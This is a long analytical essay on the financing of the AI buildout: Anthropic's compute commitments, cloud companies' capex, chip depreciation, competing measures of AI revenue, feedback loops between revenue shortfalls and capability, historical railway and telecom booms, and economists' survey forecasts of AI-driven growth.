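Anthropic's largest payments are due between late 2027 and the end of 2030, when it has committed to pay an average of 1.7 times its current annual revenue each year. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, the commitments would exceed revenue by a total of about $163 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together these would cover the gap and leave about $65 billion.

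That margin is smaller than it looks, because the calculation leaves out salaries and any computing that Anthropic has not yet ordered. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also mentions an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments that fall outside the stated total, and the calculation leaves those out too. Still, Anthropic has much more room for error than the imaginary buyer in Amodei's example, who was ruined by a 20% miss.

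Revenue could also fall. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, so Anthropic has started offering discounts to those who sign up for several years.

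Anthropic has less freedom with its own suppliers. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it uses none of their capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It pays only as each supplier delivers, so construction delays would postpone the bills. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which uses a broader count, classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Anthropic can leave the three large deals if the supplier seriously breaks the contract and fails to fix the problem, but not because customers are late.

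Anthropic has so far benefited from fixed costs. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue, because revenue had grown faster than the cost of the capacity it had already ordered, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If revenue stalled, the cost of that capacity would take up a growing share of it.

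Ordering too little computing capacity was expensive for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It blamed the loss mainly on computing bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. In Amodei's simplified example, a company that underestimates demand becomes more profitable because customers take capacity away from research, but Anthropic bought extra capacity instead.

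Ordering too little cost Anthropic a few points of margin, whereas ordering far too much could have bankrupted it. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, fell from 19% to 15%. The loss includes $2 billion of those donation charges, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit. Amodei's caution looks reasonable in hindsight, though a rival that could serve more customers may have taken some of them for good.

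Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from about 144% in the second. Another quarter of 47% growth would bring quarterly revenue to about $25 billion, or $100 billion a year, which is where Amodei's February path of tenfold annual growth should be at the end of 2026. But 47% a quarter compounds to only 4.7-fold a year. Anthropic could therefore finish 2026 on that path while growing at roughly the rate that, by Amodei's account, would ruin a firm that had bought for tenfold growth.

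AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in commitments for OpenAI, compared with $671.5 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's total includes about $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. Both totals count contracts at face value, including maximum amounts that a company may never have to spend. OpenAI has not made a public filing like Anthropic's, and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the total it could avoid spending.

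OpenAI's revenue is already behind plan. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue had not changed in two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. That is about the same proportional miss as $800 billion instead of $1 trillion. Whether the shortfall is dangerous depends on how much computing OpenAI ordered based on those projections and how much of the order it can still change.

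### What the cloud companies are spending

The cloud companies own much of the capacity that AI companies rent. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects the capex plans that the four largest spenders gave investors for 2026:

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
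| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its spending plan by $5 billion between July and October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

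These companies have profitable older businesses, so a delay that would bankrupt an AI company might only lower their earnings. Even so, Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more on capex than their operations brought in. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent 121% of its operating cash flow on capex. It sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes in the same quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Customers are also spending more on Google's cloud, where revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

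Alphabet also has about $1.08 trillion of future commitments, some extending past 2031, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Adding this to Anthropic's $900.9 billion would count some capacity twice, because chips that Google buys and rents to Anthropic appear in both Google's purchases and Anthropic's commitments. The two companies do not share the risk equally. Anthropic has to pay for the years in its contract, and Google has to find another customer if the chips are still useful after that.

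Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). A planner who judged an AI company's exposure by its capex would miss nearly all of it. Anthropic's promise to pay rent also helps the owners of the leased buildings and chips borrow money.

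### How long a chip lasts

Depreciation largely explains how Alphabet could report a profit of $26.2 billion in a quarter when its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. When a company buys a server, the cash leaves at once, but the company spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use the server. Suppose it buys $60 billion of servers. If it expects them to last six years, it records a cost of $10 billion a year. If it expects three years, it records $20 billion a year, so its reported profit is $10 billion lower in each of the first three years, even though it paid the same amount of cash.

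Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. About 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on this equipment, and the other 35% went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the same proportion held for its planned $200 billion of capex in 2026, Alphabet would spend about $130 billion on servers and networking equipment. That would cost about $22 billion a year if spread over six years, or $43 billion a year if spread over three. For this single year's purchases, the difference is about a fifth of Alphabet's annual pre-tax profit at the third-quarter pace.

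Critics say six years is too long an assumed life for AI chips. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that companies inflate their profits by lengthening the useful lives of chips in their accounts when the product cycle is only two to three years. The companies disagree on the right figure. From January 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of some of its servers to five and a half years.

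The best reply to the critics is that an outdated chip can still earn money. An owner can use new chips to train the most advanced models and move older ones to routine work, such as answering simple questions. An old chip is worth running as long as the rent it earns covers its electricity, upkeep and space. The premium Anthropic paid for short-term capacity in the third quarter suggests that computing was scarce, and scarcity keeps old chips in use.

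But that evidence comes from a period of strong demand. If customers adopt AI later than expected, owners will have spare capacity and will switch off their least efficient chips first. A chip's useful life therefore depends partly on how fast AI diffuses. A lender who tests a loan against slow adoption should also assume a shorter chip life in that test, because the two are likely to occur together.

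The price of reaching a given test score with AI has been falling about 13-fold a year, but chips do not lose value that fast. Part of the fall comes from more efficient models and software, which also let an old chip answer more questions. If the price of an answer falls 13-fold, customers have to buy 13 times as many answers for the chip's owner to earn as much as before.

Chips and the other parts of a data centre have different lifetimes. Global Data Center Hub notes that some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Anthropic will still be paying for that electricity when it needs its fourth set of chips, so it has to expect customers in the 2040s as well as in 2028.

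### What counts as AI revenue

To judge whether customers are arriving in time, a planner has to compare all this spending with AI revenue. Published totals for 2025 run from $37 billion to $1,478 billion. Dubach compares four of them and argues that none is wrong, because each measures something different:

| Source of the total | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | What American businesses knowingly spend on generative AI |
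| Sum of 68 vendors | $100–135 billion | Vendors' sales worldwide, at their latest annual pace |
| IDC | $307 billion | Software bundled with hardware, installation and other services |
| Gartner | $1,478 billion | The above, more servers and services, and the full price of devices with AI features |

The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. A $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200 to Gartner's total and nothing to IDC's. Such devices make up $389 billion of Gartner's total, although its analyst says that buyers do not choose them specifically for the AI.

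Another cause is double counting. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI research product. The product's supplier pays $50 of that to an AI company for use of its model, and the AI company pays $30 to a cloud company for computing. The three sellers report a total of $180 in revenue, but the law firm spent only $100. Dubach subtracts $11 billion for the overlap between Microsoft and OpenAI, and another $7 billion for Anthropic's sales through Amazon and Google. The $7 billion figure is Dubach's own assumption.

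Companies also differ in how they report revenue from selling another company's product. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and passes $80 to the model's developer, it can report $100 (gross revenue) or $20 (net revenue), depending on whether accounting rules treat it as the seller or as an agent. Reported revenue can therefore change even when customers spend the same amount. OpenAI's annualised revenue figure recently fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting treatment, according to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*.

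Annualised revenue, often called the run rate, can also be far above what a company has earned. If revenue grows steadily at tenfold a year, the run rate at the end of December is about 2.6 times the revenue for the whole year. The $9 billion to $10 billion that Amodei gave for 2025 must be a run rate. Anthropic cannot have earned that much in 2025, because its revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of that year and about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A run rate is useful for seeing where a fast-growing company is heading, but it can greatly overstate the revenue the company had to pay the past year's bills.

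The choice of total can reverse the conclusion. Dubach compares the totals with the capex that five large companies planned for 2026, about $690 billion. Menlo's figure is 5% of that, and Gartner's is 214%. To judge whether lenders will be repaid, Dubach prefers to use revenue backed by company filings and executives' statements, with overlaps removed. In May 2026 that revenue was $63 billion to $73 billion, or 9% to 11% of the planned capex.

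Dubach acknowledges that even this comparison is too harsh in two ways. First, perhaps only $400 billion to $500 billion of the capex is extra spending for AI. Second, revenue follows capex by 18 to 24 months, so 2026 spending should be compared with 2028 revenue. If revenue kept growing at its early 2026 pace, the $63 billion could reach about $250 billion by then, which Dubach thinks would pay for equipment that lasts five or six years. A year's delay would leave the owners well short of that in 2028 and use up a fifth of a five-year chip's life.

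The estimate of $63 billion to $73 billion also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither had published accounts. Anthropic now has, and its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Adding that would roughly double the May estimate, less any overlap with sales through the cloud companies. Anthropic's run rate was already about $19 billion when Dubach counted it, so about $49 billion a year is new business added within months.

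## How a revenue shortfall could slow AI itself

If AI revenue arrives a year late, developers may find it harder to borrow or raise money for the computing their next models need, although their existing models will work as well as before. Slow adoption can therefore hold back capability a year or two later. A planner who varies adoption and capability independently will miss this effect.

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes two connected ways AI could affect the financial system, through the financing of data centres and through adoption. Investors decide how much construction to finance, and at what interest rate, based partly on how fast they expect people to adopt AI. The amount built then limits how much AI people can use.

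### The shortfall loop

A shortfall could feed on itself in six steps:

1. **Revenue comes late.** Customers use more AI every year, but less than the builders planned for.
2. **Money becomes dearer.** Lenders charge more interest, and lower share prices mean that selling shares raises less.
3. **Companies cancel or postpone orders.** Computing equipment makes up roughly two thirds of a data centre's cost and goes in last, so a company without a binding contract can avoid most of the spending until about a year before opening.
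4. **Computing capacity grows more slowly.** This takes a while, because data centres that are nearly finished still open.
5. **Models improve more slowly.** Developers have less computing for training and experiments.
6. **Customers have less reason to expand their use.** Revenue falls further behind.

How much a revenue shortfall would delay better models depends on how much progress comes from hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's computing capacity triples every year and that better methods triple what it gets from each chip. Its effective computing then grows ninefold a year, and a model that needs 81 times today's level is two years away. If a funding squeeze cuts hardware growth to 1.5-fold a year, effective computing grows 4.5-fold a year, and the same model takes ln 81 / ln 4.5 ≈ 2.9 years. The delay could be longer, because researchers also need computing to find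 better methods.

Research might even speed up at first. In Amodei's simplified example, a company that gets half the customers it expected has more computing power left for research. Models could keep improving for a year or more after the financial trouble starts. A planner who saw strong new models in 2028 could then wrongly conclude that a 2027 shortfall had done no harm. The IMF's baseline, in which AI reaches expert level on schedule despite a loss of confidence in 2027, leaves out the later damage.

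The loop could weaken because owners of idle chips would cut their prices, making AI cheaper to use. It could also weaken if institutions are the main obstacle to adoption, as Amodei argues, because customers would keep finding uses for the models they already have. The loop is strongest if Patel is right that firms are waiting for abilities that only future models will have.

Borrowing can also become more expensive even when AI revenue is on schedule. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes much of the recent rise in interest rates to energy prices and worries about government debt. It adds that AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates (rates after inflation) by increasing the demand for capital. Barhoumi and colleagues note that the expectation of rapid AI-driven growth alone could raise real rates, years before productivity improves.

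### The scarcity loop

If demand outruns capacity, suppliers raise prices, limit how much each customer can use, or make new customers wait. A law firm that wants to run an agent on every case may be able to afford it for only one in five. In July the Bank of England warned that agents, which process far more text than chatbots, could become too expensive for widespread use.

High prices then tend to attract investment, new data centres open a year or two later, and adoption picks up again. But if every company orders at the peak of the shortage, the new capacity arrives all at once and may exceed demand, causing a revenue shortfall.

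A survey of AI use would show slow growth whether the cause was too few chips or too few customers. Chip rental prices are more informative because they rise in the first case and fall in the second.

Construction delays can cause both problems at once, because a half-built data centre earns nothing while its owner pays interest, and the customers who wanted its chips go without. According to *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), from the trade newsletter Second Order by TKN, the industry is stuck at "funding the wait from signature to handover". Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US capacity due to open in 2028.

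### What the evidence of late 2026 favours

Until the end of October, most of the evidence suggested that computing capacity was scarce. Second Order by TKN reports that Amazon's cloud business said it was sold out into 2028. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) concluded from the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon that demand for AI was very strong and spending on it "monstrous". Anthropic was paying extra to get computing capacity at short notice.

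Spending plans were also still rising. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects the combined capex of nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to reach $957 billion in 2026. TrendForce also raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%. Such growth would be unlikely if cancellations were widespread.

The first real signs of a chip surplus appeared in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. Other price data are mixed. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the rent for Nvidia's B300 chip fell to $10.85 an hour in the last week of November, while the rent for the cheaper B200 rose to $9.52. Rents for the older H100 and H200 also rose. A general surplus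 should lower rents for older chips first, so these increases are evidence against one, but weak evidence because they cover only a single week.

Share prices fell sharply in the same month. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links a 4.4% drop in the S&P 500 share index to midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres. Such limits would make computing scarcer. The drop was not caused by a loss of customers, but the limits could still start a shortfall loop at the weakest firms, which need to keep raising money and now have to pay more for it.

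The evidence suggests scarcity across the industry as a whole, though some specialist firms have already reached the second step of the shortfall loop. There are only hints of the third step. Reuters cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft is tightening its oversight of some projects by three smaller data-centre companies, which is well short of cancelling them. The newest evidence, the reports of unsold servers, counts against scarcity, so this judgement could change within months.

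### Who would lose the money

How much a shortfall slows AI depends on which companies run out of money first. The large cloud companies can withstand the largest shortfall. Most of them have low debt and high credit ratings, and they can sell shares, as Alphabet did to raise almost $85 billion in the second quarter. But they are borrowing quickly. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) cites the Bank of England's estimate that they will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. Many of the commitments are leases and guarantees that support separate companies set up to own data centres, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much the cloud companies might have to pay.

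AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have less protection from a revenue shortfall, because they owe fixed payments for years while many of their customers can leave at short notice. Their problems would also spread to the cloud companies and landlords that count on those payments.

Specialist data-centre firms, often called neoclouds, are the most exposed because they borrow heavily to buy chips and have no older business to fall back on. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) reports that the yield on the 2031 bonds of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, passed 16% in October, and that Reuters put the company's chance of default within five years at nearly 63%.

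The two figures are consistent. If safe bonds yield 4%, CoreWeave's lenders earn an extra 12 percentage points a year for the risk of default. If they would lose 60% of their money in a default, an extra 12 points compensates them for a default risk of 12/60 = 20% a year. Over five years that gives

1 − e^(−0.20 × 5) ≈ 63%

The probability lenders have in mind is probably lower than 63%, because they also want a reward for bearing risk. But the firm has to pay the high rate on new bonds whatever the true probability is, and at 16% few data centres would be worth building.

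Lenders have little to gain if AI does better than expected and a lot to lose if it does worse. Minevich cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. The July Bank of England report shows that AI has spread quickly through the riskier part of the bond market. AI companies made up 1% of an index of American high-yield bonds at the end of 2025, but 41% of new high-yield borrowing in the first half of 2026, excluding bonds that replaced old ones.

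Most of the debt so far runs for more than ten years and has paid for buildings, but more of it will soon pay for chips. The Bank cites a JP Morgan estimate that chips may need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years. Lenders usually prefer to lend for longer than a chip lasts, so either they accept shorter loans or some will hold debt that lasts longer than the equipment.

Some suppliers take on extra risk by financing their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns a stake worth $10 billion. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both the stake and a customer. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus for OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032, but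 CoreWeave's bonds still yielded 16%.

*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises the IMF's October *Global Financial Stability Report*, which reviewed 14 such circular deals made since 2023. The companies being financed sold about $300 billion of shares and borrowed $650 billion, and promised their backers $1.4 trillion of revenue in return. That is 68 cents of finance for each dollar of promised revenue. The promises are therefore poor evidence of independent demand, though the companies may well keep them.

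Official bodies mostly expect a shock to be painful but bearable. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, judges the risks to the economy and financial system to be moderate, provided that AI companies meet high earnings expectations. In July the Bank of England tested a scenario in which American share prices fall 45% over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to governments'. British GDP ends up 2.2% lower, mostly because credit becomes more expensive. British banks had already passed tests at least as severe.

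By November the Bank sounded more worried, calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and it thought trouble in one market was now more likely to spread to others. In its July scenario, the Bank had also assumed that government bond markets would keep working well. That assumption matters because the Bank thinks investors are partly relying on AI-driven growth to make government debts affordable.

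### Railways and fibre

Optimists and pessimists both cite earlier building booms, such as British railways in the 1840s and American telecoms from 1996 to 2002. In both cases, investors lost fortunes on networks that people went on to use for decades.

The British railway network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850. Investors could buy a share for a small deposit and owed the rest when the company called for it. When the calls came, many investors had to sell other shares to pay, which pushed prices down further. A compute commitment is like such a share because the buyer promises the money long before knowing what the asset will earn.

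Rail passenger numbers more than doubled between 1844 and 1850, but track grew faster, so receipts per mile fell. Railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. George Hudson, the most famous promoter, fell from power in 1849 when shareholders discovered his misleading accounts. Companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had authorised. Most of the lines they built stayed in service under larger companies, and many still carry trains.

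Builders of American telecom networks badly overestimated how fast demand was growing. Executives repeated the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which is nearly 13-fold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that it doubled about once a year. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at the first rate and 16-fold at the second. Even 16-fold growth could not fill networks designed for much more. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through each glass fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground.

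Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent money to their customers and lost it when the customers failed. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom, which had also committed accounting fraud, followed in July. Global Crossing had listed assets of over $22 billion when it failed, but a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. New owners who had paid so little could sell capacity cheaply, which helped online video and cloud computing grow.

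The parallel with AI is that use of a technology can grow quickly and the people who financed it can still be ruined because they expected faster growth. Both booms also involved supplier lending and circular deals. But most of the fibre laid in the telecom boom was still unused in 2002, whereas companies were renting AI chips as fast as suppliers could deliver them until at least the autumn of 2026. The largest AI builders also have profitable businesses, unlike Global Crossing.

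The most important difference is how long the assets last. If demand came six years late, a fibre cable with a 25-year life would still have 19 years of use left, but a chip with a five-year life would have none. A buyer of a bankrupt data centre would then get the land, the power connection and the building, and the building might need work too. The Bank of England warns that data centres can become outdated if they cannot support the latest chips. A collapse in AI investment would therefore leave later users much less cheap capacity than the telecoms crash did, unless they arrived within a few years.

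Because chips have short lives, a glut of them should also end sooner than a glut of railway track or fibre. If chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, a fifth retire each year, so owners who stopped buying would lose 40% of their capacity in two years. That would be enough to remove a large surplus even if demand didn't grow. It would take longer in practice because most AI chips are new. Trained models don't wear out, and anyone with the files and enough chips could keep running them.

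### GDP before productivity

A building boom also distorts the statistics that forecasters use to judge whether AI is working. GDP includes investment when it happens, so a data centre adds to GDP during construction, before anyone has used it. Imports offset part of this increase. If a country spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6.5 billion on imported servers, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP rises by only $3.5 billion.

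GDP *growth* depends on the change in data-centre building, so it slows as soon as building levels off. In the example below, an economy of $1,000 billion starts building data centres and imports 65% of what it needs for them. Nothing else changes until year four, when AI starts saving users time and raises output by $2 billion.

| Year | Spending on data centres | Added to GDP by building | Added by using AI | GDP growth |
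|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $3.5 billion | 0 | +0.35% |
| 2 | $20 billion | $7 billion | 0 | +0.35% |
| 3 | $20 billion | $7 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | $5 billion | $1.75 billion | $2 billion | −0.32% |

Nobody benefited from using AI until the fourth year, but a forecaster who looked only at growth would conclude that AI was transforming the economy in the first two years and had failed by the fourth.

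The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The calculation does not subtract imports or measure productivity, but many people mistook it for proof that AI was sustaining economic growth. Some of the same spending raised GDP in other countries. The Bank of England observes that AI is supporting growth through investment in the United States and through exports in East Asia, where many of the chips and servers come from.

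Payments for AI services can also be misleading. When a law firm pays $100,000 for an AI research tool, the supplier's contribution to GDP rises by up to that amount, but the law firm's falls because the tool is one of its costs. Total GDP rises only if the firm produces more with the tool, or if the people and equipment it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. A forecaster looking for diffusion can exclude construction, chipmaking and data centres, and check whether output per hour is rising in the industries that buy AI.

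## Attaching probabilities to the scenarios

A lender who finds that a loan fails only if adoption is slow still has to judge how likely slow adoption is. Many scenario writers, including Hobbs and colleagues and Korinek and colleagues, decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios.

### Whether to use numbers

One reason not to attach probabilities is that people stop thinking about a scenario when they hear it is unlikely. A board might ignore a future with a 5% chance, even if that future would bankrupt the company. Without a number, the board has to work out what it would do in that future.

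Putting a probability on a scenario can also suggest knowledge that nobody has. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reports that hundreds of economists find it "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next" with AI. A detailed scenario also has almost no chance of coming true exactly, so a probability makes sense only for a range of similar futures, which the writer must define.

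The case for attaching probabilities is that decisions depend on them anyway. In the earlier example, a firm that chose the larger order of computing capacity because of its year-two result was betting that growth had more than a two-thirds chance of arriving on schedule, even if no one wrote that down. Readers given no probabilities may also supply their own. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) calls for more forecasts of AI's economic impact. Publishing numbers lets others challenge them and later score them.

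A planner can get much of the benefit of both approaches by first discussing the scenarios without numbers, then calculating the probability at which the decision would change. Suppose a lender gains 12 if a loan is repaid and loses 60 if the borrower defaults. The loan is worth making only if the chance of default is below 12/(12 + 60), or one in six. If everyone estimates the chance at between 30% and 50%, they can decline the loan without agreeing on a figure. They need better evidence only if their estimates fall on both sides of one in six.

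### What economists and AI specialists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on these probabilities in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

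It used conditional forecasting, which means asking what will happen *if* something else happens first. METR (2025) had piloted a similar exercise with 18 people, asking how likely AI progress was to speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. Karger and colleagues asked for economic forecasts under three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
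|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Makes rapid advances, but no revolutions, in automated laboratories | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people | Load one in any American home as fast as most people | Do the dishes in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

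An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The instructions said that the scenarios described capability, not adoption, which regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay. Respondents then gave the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario as the best match for the world at the end of 2030.

The probabilities below are averages. The growth figures are medians for average annual GDP growth over the five years before each date.

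| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% |
| Growth to 2030, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth to 2030 if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Growth to 2050, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
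| Growth to 2050 if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet expected growth of only 2.5% a year, barely above the 2.4% of 2021 to 2025. Even with rapid progress, they expected growth of 3.5% by 2050, below the average of about 4.1% between 1951 and 1973. They most often explained these forecasts by slow and uneven diffusion, but also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

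The AI specialists (company staff and policy researchers) thought rapid progress only slightly more likely than the economists did, but they expected it to bring much faster long-run growth, at 5.3% a year compared with the economists' 3.5%. An economy doubles in about 13 years at 5.3% and about 20 years at 3.5%.

Economists also expected adoption to trail far behind capability. In the rapid scenario, AI can outperform every freelance programmer and paralegal by the end of 2030, but the median economist expected generative AI to assist in only 24% of work hours that year. The figure for 2050 was 62%, close to the AI specialists' 60%. The two groups therefore disagree less about how much people will eventually use AI than about what that use will produce, although an "assisted" hour could mean anything from asking AI one question to having it do a whole job.

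### Checking that the forecasts add up

Expecting much better AI and nearly ordinary growth may look inconsistent. One way to check is to weight the growth forecast for each scenario by the scenario's probability. For 2030, the median economist expected growth of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.47

This almost exactly matches their overall forecast of 2.5%. For 2050, the three medians are 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5%, and their weighted average is 2.59%, again close to the overall forecast of 2.5%. Some agreement was built in, because Karger and colleagues dropped answers whose overall forecast fell outside the range of the three conditional ones.

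The AI specialists' scenario forecasts are less consistent with their overall forecast. Their medians for 2050 are 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3%, and the weighted average of these is 3.7%, well above the 3.0% they gave overall. Medians, unlike means, don't have to combine in this way, and the gap can be large when a few people forecast very high growth. Some specialists may also have neglected their own faster scenarios when they made the overall forecast.

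The economists' forecast is low mainly because they expect little extra growth even from very capable AI. If the chance of rapid progress doubled to 28%, and the chances of the other two scenarios shrank in proportion, the weighted average for 2030 would rise only from 2.47% to 2.60%. In February 2026, economists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate monthly survey, answered Karger and colleagues' questions. Their median estimate of the chance of rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, but their median growth forecast was still 2.5%.

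### Separating two kinds of disagreement

Two economists can forecast different growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Karger and colleagues separated these causes by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit a bell curve to each person's growth forecasts, using their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Do this once for the overall forecast and once for the rapid scenario, then work out what the two curves imply for the slow and moderate scenarios combined.
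2. Pool the answers. Imagine drawing a scenario at random according to its average probability, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that person's curve. People who think a scenario likelier have more weight within it.
3. Divide the variance into the part between the scenarios' average growth rates and the part within each scenario.
4. Divide both parts again, into each person's own uncertainty and disagreement between people.

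The paper illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8.0% growth, compared with 2.0% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6.0% growth, compared with 2.4% otherwise. Each is also somewhat unsure about growth within a scenario.

The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. A has four times B's weight in the rapid scenario, so its average growth is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. The average otherwise is 2.24%. The variance between the scenarios is therefore

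0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² ≈ 5.39

out of a total of 6.05, or 89%. To isolate the disagreement about capability, give both people the same growth rates, 7.6% and 2.24%, and let only their probabilities differ. A then expects 4.38% and B expects 2.78%, which accounts for 0.65 of the variance. Their disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounts for only 0.19.

The real economists are very different from A and B:

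| Source of variance in growth forecasts for 2030 | A and B | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 10.7% | 0.3% |
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |

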